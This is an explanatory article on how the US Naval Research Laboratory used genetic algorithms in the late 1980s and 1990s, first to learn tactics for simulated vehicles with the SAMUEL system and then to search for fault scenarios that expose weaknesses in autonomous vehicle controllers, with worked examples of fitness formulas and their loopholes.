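# Genetic algorithm testing of intelligent military controllers at the Naval Research Laboratory in the 1990s

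## Controllers, fault tests and genetic algorithms before 1992

In the early 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington tested the software of autonomous vehicles with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate answers, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) subjected a vehicle's software to simulated faults. Each candidate was a set of faults, and they used the algorithm to search for combinations that produced noteworthy behaviour. "Test and evaluation" is the military's term for measuring whether a system meets its requirements and works in its mission.

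### The controller and its simulator

A controller is the software that repeatedly reads a vehicle's sensors and sets its speed, heading or control surfaces. Schultz and Grefenstette's August 1992 conference paper, *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a small controller for a simulated underwater vehicle that has to cross a minefield and reach a meeting point. At each step the controller receives the vehicle's turning rate and speed, the elapsed time, the range and bearing of the meeting point, and seven sonar readings, each covering 10 degrees of the view ahead. It then sets one of 13 turning rates and one of 9 speeds. One of its rules amounts to going straight if the goal lies roughly ahead and the middle sonar cell shows nothing close.

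Each command changes the next set of readings. A hard right turn moves a mine from the middle sonar cell to one further left, and the controller has to act on the new readings. Engineers call this a closed loop, and because of it, the response to a single set of readings is not enough to judge a controller. A steering error of five degrees may disappear over the next ten steps, or it may make the vehicle hit a mine.

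A simulator completes the control loop. It models the vehicle and its surroundings, calculates where each command takes the vehicle, and computes what the sensors would read there. It can also deliberately add errors to the readings. In the minefield example, the sonar values contain random noise, and a sonar cell occasionally misses a mine or registers a "ghost" where there is none. Each run, or episode, starts in front of a newly generated minefield and ends when the vehicle comes within 50 units of its target, hits a mine or runs out of time. The simulator then gives a score of 1.0 if the vehicle arrived, or 50 / (50 + range) if it was lost, where range is the remaining distance to the target. A vehicle lost 150 units from the target scores 0.25, and one lost 950 units away scores 0.05.

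Schultz and Grefenstette give the usual reasons for using a simulator. Mistakes on a real vehicle can be costly or dangerous, and a simulator can often run faster than real time. Brutzman's 1992 thesis, *NPS AUV Integrated Simulator*, opens with a further problem, that nobody can get at an underwater vehicle while it is operating.

### Picking faults by hand

Engineers traditionally test a controller in a simulator by injecting faults, which are defects such as a compass that reads eight degrees off, a rudder that jams or a sonar cell that stops working. The engineer picks a fault, decides how severe it is and when it starts, then runs an episode to see whether the vehicle still reaches its destination. The starting conditions and the faults, with their severity and timing, make up a fault scenario, which is one complete test case.

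This works well enough for single faults that an engineer can think of, but faults can combine in too many ways to test them all. Suppose a vehicle has 20 possible faults, each either absent or present at one of 10 severities. Each fault then has 11 settings, and there are 11^20 combinations, about 6.7 × 10^20. At a thousand episodes a second, far faster than was realistic in 1992, running them all would take about 21 billion years. If each fault can also start at any of 100 moments, it has 1 + (10 × 100) = 1,001 settings, and the number of combinations rises to about 10^60.

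A tester can limit the tests to small combinations of faults. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, and with 10 severities for each fault, that gives 19,000 scenarios, which would take about two weeks to run at a minute per episode. Triples give 1.14 million scenarios, which would take more than two years. Someone choosing by hand will test only a tiny fraction of even the pairs, and will mostly choose the ones that already looked suspicious.

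Real systems have the same problem. In *Evolutionary testing as both a testing and redesign tool*, Anderson, Bonabeau and Scott (2004) worked on the valve and pump controls of a ship's fire main, and noted that complex control systems usually have too many fault scenarios to test exhaustively. The Department of Defense (2018) acknowledged that testing every state and every range of inputs, once standard practice, was no longer achievable for autonomous systems. In the mid-1990s, the Navy's own flight testers at Patuxent River, Maryland, faced the problem when testing expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, in this case to advise a pilot in combat. Davies, McMaster and Stark wrote in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* that no rigorous method for testing such systems existed.

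### How a genetic algorithm works

If a tester can run only a few thousand of 10^20 possible scenarios, the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. A genetic algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenarios.

Suppose a hypothetical underwater vehicle has eight possible faults, ignoring their severity and timing. The encoding is a string of eight digits, each 1 if the corresponding fault is on and 0 if it is off. In the string 00100100, faults 3 and 6 (say, a biased compass and a sluggish rudder) are on and the others are off. A tester could run all 256 possible strings, but the steps are the same for 20 faults.

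The search begins with a population of strings, usually random ones. This example uses four. The simulator runs each string as a fault scenario, and a formula called the fitness function scores the outcome. Here the score is the distance in metres by which the vehicle misses its goal. A larger miss makes a string fitter because the tester is looking for faults that make the controller perform badly.

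| Generation | String | Faults on | Miss (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 00100100 | 3, 6 | 60 |
| First | 10000001 | 1, 8 | 30 |
| First | 01001000 | 2, 5 | 10 |
| First | 00000010 | 7 | 0 |
| Second | 00100001 | 3, 8 | 20 |
| Second | 10000100 | 1, 6 | 80 |
| Second | 00001000 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 01100101 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 140 |

The next step is to select parents. John Holland, who conceived genetic algorithms in the United States in the late 1960s, made a string's chance of selection proportional to its fitness. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) compares this to a roulette wheel on which fitter candidates have wider slices. The first string above has 60 per cent of the wheel, the second 30, the third 10 and the fourth none. Suppose that four spins pick the first string twice and the second and third once each.

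Crossover then cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the tails. Cutting 0010|0100 and 1000|0001 in the middle gives 00100001 and 10000100. Cutting 00|100100 and 01|001000 after the second digit gives 00001000 and 01100100. Mutation then flips each digit with a small probability, usually below 0.01 according to McMinn. Here it flips the last digit of 01100100, which switches on fault 8. Mutation is necessary because no string in the first generation has fault 4 on, so crossover alone could never produce a scenario that includes it.

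In the last step, replacement, the four new strings take the place of the old ones. The simulator runs them, and the cycle repeats up to a set number of generations. In the example, the average miss has risen from 25 metres to 60, and one scenario produces a miss more than twice as large as any in the first generation.

Encoding a fault's severity in ordinary binary can make the search harder. Four binary digits can hold a severity from 0 to 10, but 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the search has to flip all four digits at once to raise the severity from 7 to 8. McMinn describes the usual remedy, the Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single digit (7 becomes 0100 and 8 becomes 1100). If selection favours the best strings too strongly, their descendants fill the population and it loses its variety, but if it favours them too weakly, the search makes little progress.

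### What such a search can and cannot establish

The search depends heavily on the fitness function. If the score were 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else, nearly every early string would score 0, and selection could not distinguish among them. McMinn calls such flat regions plateaux, and a search across them is no better than guessing. Partial credit avoids this problem, as with the miss distance here or the 50 / (50 + range) formula in the minefield.

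Even a good score can lead a search to the wrong place. Suppose that the string 01100101 produces a miss of 140 metres, and that changing any single digit makes the miss smaller. The string is then a local optimum, which means it is better than its near neighbours but not necessarily the best overall. Suppose also that faults 1, 4 and 7 do nothing alone or in pairs, but together carry the vehicle 900 metres off. Hill climbing, which keeps one candidate and moves only to better neighbours, would stop at 140 metres. A population has many starting points and a better chance of escape, but it can also stall once its members have become alike. This is awkward for a tester, because a person would fail to guess this combination of faults, and the algorithm gets no higher score for finding one or two of the three.

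If a search finds a scenario in which the vehicle crashes, anyone can rerun it to confirm the crash, though this doesn't show that the scenario could occur in the real world. A search that finds no crash shows very little. A population of 100 strings over 100 generations uses at most 10,000 episodes, which is about 1.5 × 10^-17 of the combinations in the 20-fault example. Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, notes that search algorithms in general cannot guarantee to find the best solution, and that testing cannot prove a program free of bugs. Both limits apply to a genetic algorithm used for testing.

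### Search in software testing up to 1992

Programmers had already used search to find test cases. Myra Cohen dates the start of this field to a 1976 paper by Miller and Spooner. In their method, according to McMinn, the tester chose one path through a program and wrote a version containing only that path, with each decision turned into a measure of how close its condition was to being true. A numerical routine then adjusted the inputs until all the conditions held.

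The idea went mostly unused until Korel (1990), in *Automated Software Test Data Generation*, ran the real program instead of a rewritten one and watched where it left the chosen path. His short example program reports the smallest and largest of certain elements in an array of 100 numbers. At the start each element equals its own position, and the program takes element 39 as its first maximum. The chosen path requires the next element examined, number 51, to be no larger than that maximum, so the run is off by 51 − 39 = 12. Korel's procedure tries raising and lowering each input by one, one input at a time. Changing elements 1 to 38 makes no difference. Raising element 39 by one cuts the gap to 11, so the procedure takes a bigger step in the same direction, adding 100, and the program takes the right branch. Three more rounds bring it to the end of the path.

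Because this is a local search, it can get stuck. McMinn gives the example of code that runs only if a = b, b = c and c is below zero. If all three variables start at 10, the first two conditions already hold, and the procedure is not allowed to break them. Changing c alone breaks b = c, so the search fails, even though setting all three variables to −1 would satisfy all three conditions.

In 1992 Xanthakis and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which by McMinn's account was the first use of evolutionary search for this kind of test generation. They applied it only to the parts of a program that random inputs had failed to reach. The tester still had to choose a path, and the fitness function added up how far each condition on that path was from being satisfied.

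In the Navy fault search, from the same year, Schultz and his colleagues looked directly for bad or otherwise noteworthy behaviour. Korel and Xanthakis looked for inputs that would make a program run a chosen piece of its code. Reaching that code does not show that the program is wrong, so someone still has to check the output. Schultz and his colleagues also could not write down the controller's inputs in advance, because the readings at step 50 depend on what the controller did in the previous 49 steps. They could fix the fault scenario beforehand, so they searched over scenarios. They scored each one by how the vehicle fared in the simulator, which in principle requires no view of the controller's code. Simulated noise adds a difficulty that Korel's example does not have, because the same scenario may end well on one run and badly on the next.

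Alan Schultz, John Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong were already familiar with genetic algorithms. Schultz and Grefenstette worked at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, part of the Naval Research Laboratory. De Jong had written his doctoral thesis on genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in 1975, the year Holland published the field's founding book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Schultz and Grefenstette still cited that thesis in 1992 on how to select parents. Grefenstette had written GENESIS, a standard genetic algorithm program, and had published a paper in 1986 on tuning the settings of such algorithms. A specialised version of GENESIS became the learning part of SAMUEL, the centre's system for evolving a vehicle's rules in simulation. By 1992 the centre therefore had a genetic algorithm connected to vehicle simulators. To search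 for faults instead of rules, its researchers had to change what the population contained and what the fitness function rewarded.

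## Learning tactics in simulation with SAMUEL, 1989–1992

The laboratory's researchers used a genetic algorithm to write controllers before they used one to test them. *Incremental Learning of Control Strategies with Genetic Algorithms*, from 1989, describes their system, SAMUEL, as three connected parts: a simulator of the task, an interpreter that runs a set of rules in the simulator, and a genetic algorithm that looks for better rules. The name stands for Strategy Acquisition Method Using Empirical Learning and also honours Art Samuel, a machine-learning pioneer who worked on checkers.

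At the time, engineers usually got rules like these from human experts, which took a lot of work. With SAMUEL, they would mainly need a simulator and a formula for scoring each episode. Each member of SAMUEL's population is a complete controller made up of rules, whereas the older "classifier systems" of John Holland and others applied the genetic algorithm to individual rules. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) limited each controller to 32 rules in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*.

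### How the rules choose an action

A SAMUEL rule has conditions on the sensors and a setting for one or more controls. For example, one rule is for a plane that has to escape a homing missile. It applies if the plane's last turn was between 0 and 45 degrees and 4 to 14 seconds have passed since it detected the missile. The missile must also be 500 to 1,400 units away, with a heading between 330 and 90 degrees and a speed of 50 to 850. The action is to turn at 90 degrees. A heading of 0 means that the missile points straight at the plane, and headings wrap around, so "330 to 90" runs from 330 through 0 to 90.

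The rules' conditions are wide because the plane's six sensors can produce over 25 million combinations of readings. Even so, 32 rules will leave some combinations uncovered. SAMUEL handles these by partial matching. It counts how many of each rule's conditions fit the current readings and keeps the rules with the highest count. If no rule fits all six readings but three rules fit five, SAMUEL chooses the action from those three.

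SAMUEL's rules compete by bidding. Every rule has a strength, a number that estimates how well episodes turn out when the rule is used. Each possible action gets a bid equal to the strength of the strongest rule that recommends it, and SAMUEL picks an action at random in proportion to the bids. Suppose two rules with strengths of 600 and 500 recommend a right turn, and a third with a strength of 200 recommends a left turn. The bids are 600 and 200, so the plane turns right 75 per cent of the time. SAMUEL does not add together the strengths of rules that agree, so many weak rules cannot outbid one strong rule. If the controller sets both turn and speed, SAMUEL holds a separate competition for each, and the two settings can come from different rules.

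### Credit for a result that comes late

The simulator gives a score only at the end of an episode, by which time many rules may have fired. A turn in the third second may have saved the plane in the fifteenth. Working out which rules deserve the credit is the subject of Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, and SAMUEL uses a method called the Profit Sharing Plan. At the end of each episode, it updates every active rule, meaning each rule that competed at some step and recommended the action SAMUEL chose. If the episode's payoff is r, the rule's estimated mean payoff μ and variance v change as follows:

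μ ← (1 − c)μ + cr

v ← (1 − c)v + c(μ − r)²

The constant c sets how much the latest episode counts. Grefenstette and colleagues define the rule's strength as μ − σ, where σ, the standard deviation, is the square root of v. A rule is therefore strong only if its payoff is high on average and fairly consistent.

For example, a rule with a mean of 600 and a variance of 40,000 has a σ of 200 and a strength of 400. If c is 0.1 and the plane escapes, for a payoff of 1,000, the new mean is 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 640. Using this new mean, the variance becomes 0.9 × 40,000 + 0.1 × (640 − 1,000)² = 48,960, so σ is about 221 and the strength rises by 19 points to about 419. If the missile had instead hit the plane after eight seconds, for a payoff of 80, the mean would be 548 and σ about 241, and the strength would fall by 93 points to about 307. The actual runs used c = 0.01, which makes the changes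 much smaller. The escape would then raise the strength from 400 to about 401.

Under the Profit Sharing Plan, a useless rule that fires during a successful episode has its value adjusted towards the same payoff as the rule that saved the plane, because the plan does not identify which turn mattered. SAMUEL relies on repetition to separate the two rules, since the useless one should also fire in many episodes that end badly.

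### Breeding whole rule sets

The genetic algorithm works on whole rule sets. In the standard 1990 settings, it kept a population of 100 and ran each rule set for 20 episodes with random starting conditions. A rule set's fitness is its average payoff minus a baseline, which slowly follows the population's mean payoff less one standard deviation. If the mean is 500 and the standard deviation 150, the baseline settles near 350. A rule set that averages 650 then has a fitness of 300, one that averages 400 has a fitness of 50, and one that averages below 350 leaves no offspring. The moving baseline maintains selection pressure as the whole population improves.

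Crossover keeps each rule whole and divides the rules of two parents between two offspring. It is designed to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful episode, since a manoeuvre may need all of them. When Grefenstette and colleagues ran SAMUEL on the missile task without crossover, the controllers were significantly worse throughout the run.

By 1992 SAMUEL had six more operators, which change the rules within one rule set. Mutation makes a random change, such as widening a sonar condition from 150–200 to 10–200. Creep makes the smallest possible change, from 150–200 to 140–200. When a very general rule fires in a successful episode, specialize creates a narrower rule based on the sensor readings at the time. If the missile was 500 units away on a scale of 0 to 1,500, the new condition runs from 300 to 1,000, about halfway to each end of the scale. Generalize widens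 the conditions of a rule that fired on a partial match until they fit the readings. Merge combines two strong rules that recommend the same action into one that covers both situations. Delete removes rules that are weak, have not fired recently or duplicate a stronger rule.

Each of these except "delete" works on a copy of the rule and leaves the original in place to compete with it. Schultz and Grefenstette explain that this let them change rules much more aggressively, because a bad change does little damage.

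A population of 100 rule sets, each tested in 20 simulated episodes, needs 2,000 episodes per generation, or 400,000 over the 200 generations of a typical 1990 run. The laboratory spread this work over a 128-processor computer. Grefenstette and colleagues also tried dividing the 2,000 episodes differently. Twenty rule sets with 100 episodes each improved quickly, then stalled once they had become alike. Five hundred rule sets with four episodes each were scored more roughly and improved slowly at first, but eventually did as well as the standard 100.

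### Four tasks

Schultz and Grefenstette reported results for four simulated tasks in 1992. All the figures are percentages of successful episodes.

| Task | What the vehicle faces | Starting rules | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 25 stationary mines | Written by hand | 8 | 96 |
| Missile evasion | One homing missile | Random turns | 31 | 82 |
| Dogfighting | A plane that follows fixed rules | Random turns | 40 | 83 |
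| Tracking | Prey on a random course | Written by hand | 22 | 72 |

The navigation task is the minefield described earlier. Vehicles that steered at random never reached the meeting point, so Schultz and Grefenstette supplied four simple steering rules and left the speed to chance. They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. Their text gives 100 generations for this task, but their summary table gives 50 for all four tasks. The gain from 8 to 96 per cent is large, but the starting rules were deliberately crude. One always turned the vehicle hard in the same direction when something lay ahead, even if the other side was clearer. The experiment didn't compare SAMUEL with a controller that an engineer had worked hard on.

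In the missile task, the missile starts faster than the plane but loses speed as it turns, and it falls if it slows too much. The plane can turn more tightly, and its controller chooses only the rate of turn, from nine settings. The figures are averages over 20 runs of 50 generations.

The dogfighting task gives both planes the same sensors and controls, and each can destroy the other by pointing at it within range. The learner gets full payoff for destroying its opponent, partial payoff for a draw and nothing if it is destroyed. The 40 per cent reported for the random controller and the 83 per cent for the final one may not measure the same thing, because Schultz and Grefenstette write that the random controller "defeats" the opponent and the final one "evades" it. If random turns did destroy the opponent in 40 per cent of fights, the opponent must have flown poorly.

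In the tracking task, the tracker must follow its prey without being noticed. It can sense the prey from further away than the prey can sense it. If the tracker comes too close, the prey may detect and capture it, with a probability that depends on the tracker's distance and speed. This task had the lowest final score, 72 per cent. Schultz and Grefenstette point out that the prey often turns straight towards the tracker at high speed, which can trap even a careful tracker.

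They also tested the best navigation rules from the 25-mine experiment, with no further learning, in minefields unlike those used in training. With 25 drifting mines, the vehicle still arrived in 91 per cent of episodes. The figure fell to 46 per cent with 50 stationary mines and 41 per cent with 50 drifting mines. Using the hand-written starting rules, the vehicle arrived in 1 per cent of episodes or fewer in all three minefields.

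Drifting mines made little difference because the controller reacts to where the mines are at each step instead of planning a path. The drop with 50 mines is steeper than it would be if every mine added its own small, independent risk. In that case, a vehicle that survives 25 mines 96 per cent of the time would survive 50 about 92 per cent of the time. Schultz and Grefenstette partly blame the coarse and noisy sonar. At its maximum range of 200 units, a 10-degree sonar cell is about 35 units wide, so the controller may fail to detect gaps in a dense field.

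### Why failures get partial credit

The payoff formulas shape what SAMUEL learns. The navigation task uses the 50 / (50 + range) formula given earlier. In the missile task the payoff is:

- 1,000 if the plane escapes
- 10t if the missile hits it at time t, with t between 1 and 20 seconds

A plane hit after 3 seconds therefore scores 30, and one hit after 18 seconds scores 180. Without partial credit, both would score zero, and SAMUEL could not rank the rule set that kept the plane alive longer higher than the other.

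Partial credit matters most when success is rare. Planes that turn at random escape 31 per cent of the time, so 20 episodes would usually include about six escapes, enough for some comparison between rule sets even without partial credit. Random steering never succeeds in the minefield, and even partial credit was not enough there, because the specialize operator needs a successful episode to copy from. Schultz and Grefenstette therefore had to write starting rules, which needed to succeed only occasionally.

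Partial credit also has to stay small compared with success. In the missile task, a rule set that always survives until the last second and is then hit averages 200 points. One that escapes in 4 episodes out of 20 and is hit after one second in the other 16 scores slightly higher, averaging 208. The navigation formula gives failures more credit. A vehicle that always hits a mine 60 units from the goal scores 50 / 110, or 0.45. One that arrives 40 per cent of the time and is otherwise lost 950 units away scores only 0.43, so the formula ranks the controller that never arrives higher. SAMUEL reached 96 per cent despite this flaw.

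### Training in a noisier world

A controller that works in a simulator may fail on a real vehicle, because no simulator is exact. Schultz and Grefenstette argued in 1992 that learned behaviours are applicable as long as the simulation is more variable and noisy than the real world. They based this on the 1990 article by Grefenstette and colleagues and a short conference paper about noise differences, *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition* (Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz, 1990).

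Grefenstette and colleagues used one version of the missile simulator for training and another, the "target environment", for testing. Every 10 generations they took the best 20 per cent of the rule sets, ran each for another 100 training episodes, and tested the best performer on 100 episodes in the target environment. They repeated each condition 20 times.

The first experiment used two sets of starting conditions, fixed and variable. Under fixed conditions, the missile always started 1,000 units from the plane, aimed straight at it, at a speed of 700. Under variable conditions, the distance could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200, the speed from 560 to 840, and the aim up to 72 degrees off to either side. The missile could come from any direction in both cases.

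Controllers trained under fixed conditions did well under those conditions but much worse under variable ones. When Grefenstette and colleagues gradually increased the variation over 21 target environments, their performance declined steadily. This could happen, the researchers suggest, because a rule such as "wait three steps, then turn hard right" can work every time in training if the missile always starts at the same speed, but fail as soon as the speed changes. Controllers trained under variable conditions took longer to learn but did well across the whole range, although under fixed conditions they did slightly worse than the controllers trained for them.

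The second experiment added noise to the readings of the missile's range, bearing, heading and speed. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of each sensor's full range, or 36 degrees for heading, so a true heading of 66 degrees could easily appear as 90. Controllers trained with perfect sensors did poorly with noisy ones, but those trained with noisy sensors did not do significantly worse with perfect ones.

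Grefenstette and colleagues concluded, fairly cautiously, that training works best when the simulator matches the target environment, and that if it can't match, too much variety and noise is safer than too little. The 1992 version of this conclusion is stronger, since it treats the extra variety and noise as a condition under which the learned behaviour will work. The experiments do not support the stronger claim, because the training and target environments were versions of the same simple two-dimensional simulator, and the target contained no physics that the training version lacked. The noise affected only the sensors. Grefenstette and colleagues named another source of error, controls that fail to carry out a command exactly, but left it out.

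In *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), Schultz and Grefenstette acknowledged that the earlier study had used two simulators that differed only in noise and starting conditions, while real systems usually differ from their models in many other ways, such as timing and how the sensors behave. They planned to train controllers in simulation and run them on two wheeled Nomad 200 robots. This was a much harder test, because the robots' simulator did not model communication delays well or capture all the irregularities of the sensors. The paper gives no success rates from the robots.

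Later research supports the cautious version, with exceptions. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) summarised the 1990 work and a 1995 study by Jakobi and colleagues as showing that a close match between simulated and real noise is best, and that too much noise is better than too little. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) tested software agents on 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In several of them, agents trained without noise did better in a noisy game than agents trained in that same noisy game. This tended to happen when both kinds of agent had explored similar situations during training. The 2024 noise changed what happened after a move, while the 1990 noise changed what the controller could see, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend extra noise as a general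 rule.

### From learning to testing

The opponents in these tasks did not learn, although researchers later let both sides evolve. The missile always homed in the same way, the enemy pilot followed fixed rules, and the prey and the drifting mines moved at random. A final score of 82 or 96 per cent is therefore an average over randomly drawn situations, with no search for those the controller handled worst.

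The 1990 experiments also showed that a genetic algorithm readily exploits any regularity in a simulator. This is a problem if the controller must work elsewhere, but a tester can use the same tendency to look for a controller's weaknesses. The best navigation rules still lost the vehicle in about 4 minefields out of 100. In training, SAMUEL used losses to score rule sets and adjust the strengths of the rules involved, but it did not search for what the bad minefields had in common. To do that, a tester keeps the rules fixed and evolves the circumstances. Each member of the population is a set of starting conditions and faults, the same controller runs in all of them, and scenarios in which the vehicle does badly get high scores.

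## Searching for fault scenarios at the Naval Research Laboratory, 1992–1997

Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong presented this kind of search in a paper, *Adaptive Testing of Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, at a symposium on autonomous underwater vehicles in Washington in June 1992. The 1993 *IEEE Expert* article came next, followed by a chapter titled *Learning to Break Things* in the 1997 *Handbook of Evolutionary Computation*.

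According to a 1992 abstract reprinted in *Information Technology Division Technical Paper Abstracts* (Wiley, 1993), autonomous vehicles are expected to need sophisticated controllers to keep performing when they develop faults. The tester therefore puts faults in the vehicle to find weaknesses in the software. If an aircraft crashes after its engine and rudder both fail completely, the tester learns nothing about the controller, because there may be no software that could have saved the aircraft. But if it crashes because its height sensor reads six metres too high, the controller probably has a weakness that an engineer can repair.

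### The controller

The controller that Schultz and his colleagues tested flew a simulated aircraft, although the symposium was about underwater vehicles. It had a subsumption architecture, a design that Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in the mid-1980s. An engineer builds such a controller from layers of simple behaviours that all run at once. In an aircraft, the bottom layer might keep the wings level, the next hold a set height, and a third steer towards a runway. A higher layer can override, or "subsume", a lower one. When the aircraft has to turn, the steering layer replaces the command to stay level with a command to bank.

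The layers exchange few messages and mostly affect each other through the vehicle's motion. For example, when the steering layer banks the aircraft, the aircraft loses height, and the height layer responds to the lower reading by raising the nose. An engineer can write and check each layer separately, but cannot easily predict from them what the whole controller will do.

Engineers who tried the architecture complained that very similar situations could call for different actions, depending on the context, and that a low layer sometimes needed to override a high one. They also complained that even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller.

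The last complaint matters for fault testing because a fault is a change to the vehicle. Suppose the elevator, which pitches the nose up and down, loses half its range. The height layer takes longer to regain altitude after a turn, while the steering layer keeps banking as steeply as before. Each layer still works as designed, but the aircraft gets lower with every turn. Testers who checked the layers one at a time would miss this, so they have to run the whole controller in the simulator.

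Such controllers are also reactive, meaning they turn sensor readings directly into commands. Schultz and Grefenstette pointed out that reactive components always have some action available but cannot reason explicitly about the future. A controller therefore acts on a false height reading as quickly as on a true one, unless someone has written a behaviour that checks the reading against other sensors.

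### Running one scenario

This example of how such a search can work uses a hypothetical aircraft that has to land on a runway. The encoding, formulas and figures are invented.

Each member of the population is a list of settings. Some settings give the starting conditions, and the rest describe up to three faults, each with a type, a trigger and a severity from 0 to 1.

| Part of the scenario | Setting |
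|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 4 km from the runway, 300 metres up, crosswind of 5 metres per second |
| Fault 1 | Height sensor reads too high; starts below 100 metres; severity 0.3 |
| Fault 2 | Rudder moves less than commanded; starts after 30 seconds; severity 0.3 |
| Fault 3 | None |

At a severity of 1, the height sensor would be 20 metres off, so 0.3 means an error of 6 metres. For the rudder, the severity is the share of each command that is lost. The scenario's overall severity is the average over the three slots, here 0.2.

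A trigger can be a time or a condition of the vehicle. Conditions are useful because the aircraft does not reach a given point at the same time in every run. If the most dangerous moment comes just before touchdown, a fault set to start below 20 metres will always occur around then. One set to start after 90 seconds may come too early in a headwind or after landing in a tailwind.

The simulator applies these faults to both the readings the controller receives and the commands it sends. When the aircraft is at 80 metres, the simulator adds 6 metres to the reading, and the controller acts as it would at 86. If the controller then commands 10 degrees of rudder, the simulator moves the rudder by only 7. The run continues until the aircraft lands, crashes or runs out of time. Testers do not have to change the controller's code to insert the faults, which is important because they would then be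 testing a different program.

Suppose the aircraft lands hard and well to one side of the runway's centre line, and the simulator scores the landing 0.3 on a scale from 0 for a crash to 1 for a perfect landing. Whether that makes the scenario a good one depends on what the tester wants to find.

### Mild faults that cause trouble and severe ones that don't

Schultz and colleagues reported in 1993 that they had used the method to find a minimal set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and a maximal set that the vehicle can tolerate without a significant loss of performance.

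If the tester simply rewarded the worst crash, the genetic algorithm would tend to switch on every fault at full severity. To find a minimal failing fault set, the fitness function has to reward poor performance but penalise severity. A simple version is:

fitness = (1 − score) / severity

To find a maximal tolerated fault set, it has to reward good performance and severity together:

fitness = score × severity

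The table applies both formulas to three scenarios. Scenario B is the landing described above.

| Scenario | Severity | Score | Fitness in the search for failures | Fitness in the search for tolerated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The aircraft performs worst in scenario A, which is unsurprising given how severe the faults are. The search for failures gives B about three times the fitness of A, because much milder faults impair the landing nearly as much. If these three scenarios were the whole population and selection were proportional to fitness, B would have about a 73 per cent chance of being selected in each draw. In the search for tolerated faults, C would have an 82 per cent chance, because the aircraft lands well despite faults almost as severe as those in A.

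Crossover can then exchange faults between scenarios, and mutation can change a fault's kind, trigger or severity. Suppose one of B's offspring keeps the height error but loses the rudder fault, which lowers the scenario's severity to 0.1. If the aircraft still lands badly, with a score of 0.35, the fitness rises to 0.65 / 0.1 = 6.5, and the rudder fault was hardly needed. If the score instead rises to 0.95, the fitness drops to 0.5 and the offspring will probably leave no descendants. Over many generations, this removes faults that contribute little. The search for tolerated faults instead adds faults as long as the aircraft can still land.

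An engineer can use both results. Scenario B suggests that the controller may need repair, since a good one should cope with a height error of 6 metres and a slightly weak rudder. Scenario C may show that the aircraft can survive a fault its designers expected to be fatal. If it can't survive the same fault in a calmer approach, the designers will want to know why.

### Loopholes in the formulas

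The search can exploit flaws in these formulas. Suppose scenario D has a severity of only 0.01 and a score of 0.95. The landing was nearly perfect, but D's fitness in the search for failures is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, higher than B's, because dividing by a very small severity turns a trivial loss into a large fitness.

One remedy is to add a constant to the severity. With (1 − score) / (severity + 0.1), D gets 0.45, A gets 1.0 and B gets 2.3, which is a more sensible order. The tester could also give a fitness of zero to any scenario with a score above 0.8, since the aircraft has not really failed, but that would create a plateau if most early scenarios ended in good landings.

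The formula for tolerated faults has a similar problem. A scenario with a severity of 1.0 and a score of 0.65 gets 0.65 and narrowly beats C, although losing a third of the score is a significant loss. Squaring the score lowers this scenario to 0.42 and gives C 0.57, so C ranks higher.

Faults that never start are a bigger loophole. If a scenario contains three faults of severity 1 that start above 5,000 metres, and the aircraft never climbs above 300 metres, it will land normally and the formula will count three total failures as survived. The tester can avoid this by multiplying each fault's severity by the fraction of the approach during which it is active. A fault of severity 0.9 active for the last 2 seconds of a 60-second approach would then count as 0.9 × 2 / 60 = 0.03. In the search for failures, this favours brief faults at the worst possible moment, which are probably what a tester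 wants to find.

Two active faults can also cancel out. If a sensor has errors of +8 and −8 degrees, the controller receives a correct reading, but the severity still counts both errors. A search for tolerated faults would readily find such pairs. A tester can rule out this case by allowing only one error per sensor, but other cases are harder to foresee, such as an elevator stuck slightly nose-down that offsets a false pitch reading.

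### How minimal is minimal?

The best scenario at the end of a run is minimal only among those the search has tried. A tester can partly check whether it is minimal by removing one fault at a time. If the scenario has three faults and the aircraft lands well whenever any one of them is missing, all three are necessary for the failure. The tester can also lower the severities to narrow the result further. If a fault causes a failure at severity 1 but not at 0, with a single threshold in between, four tests that each halve the remaining interval will locate the threshold to within one sixteenth.

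These checks do not show that the set is the smallest possible. Two quite different faults may cause a crash at a lower total severity, and the search may never have tried them together. Schultz and his colleagues wrote of "a minimal set" and "a maximal set", which does not imply that they had found the smallest or largest set.

A maximal tolerated fault set is not a safety limit, because an aircraft that survives three severe faults may still crash with only two of them, or with milder versions of all three. If a stuck elevator offsets a false pitch reading, for example, repairing the elevator may make the aircraft crash. A controller may also respond correctly to a large sensor error and badly to a small one. A height reading that suddenly jumps by 50 metres may fail a plausibility check and make the controller switch to a backup sensor, while an error of 6 metres passes the check and affects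 every command that follows. The tolerated set is therefore evidence about only one scenario, and the tester still has to run the milder ones.

A tester also usually wants to find more than one kind of failure. If the population loses its variety, the tester may have 100 versions of the same bad landing after 50 generations. Once an engineer repairs that weakness, all 100 scenarios may become harmless and give a new search little to start from.

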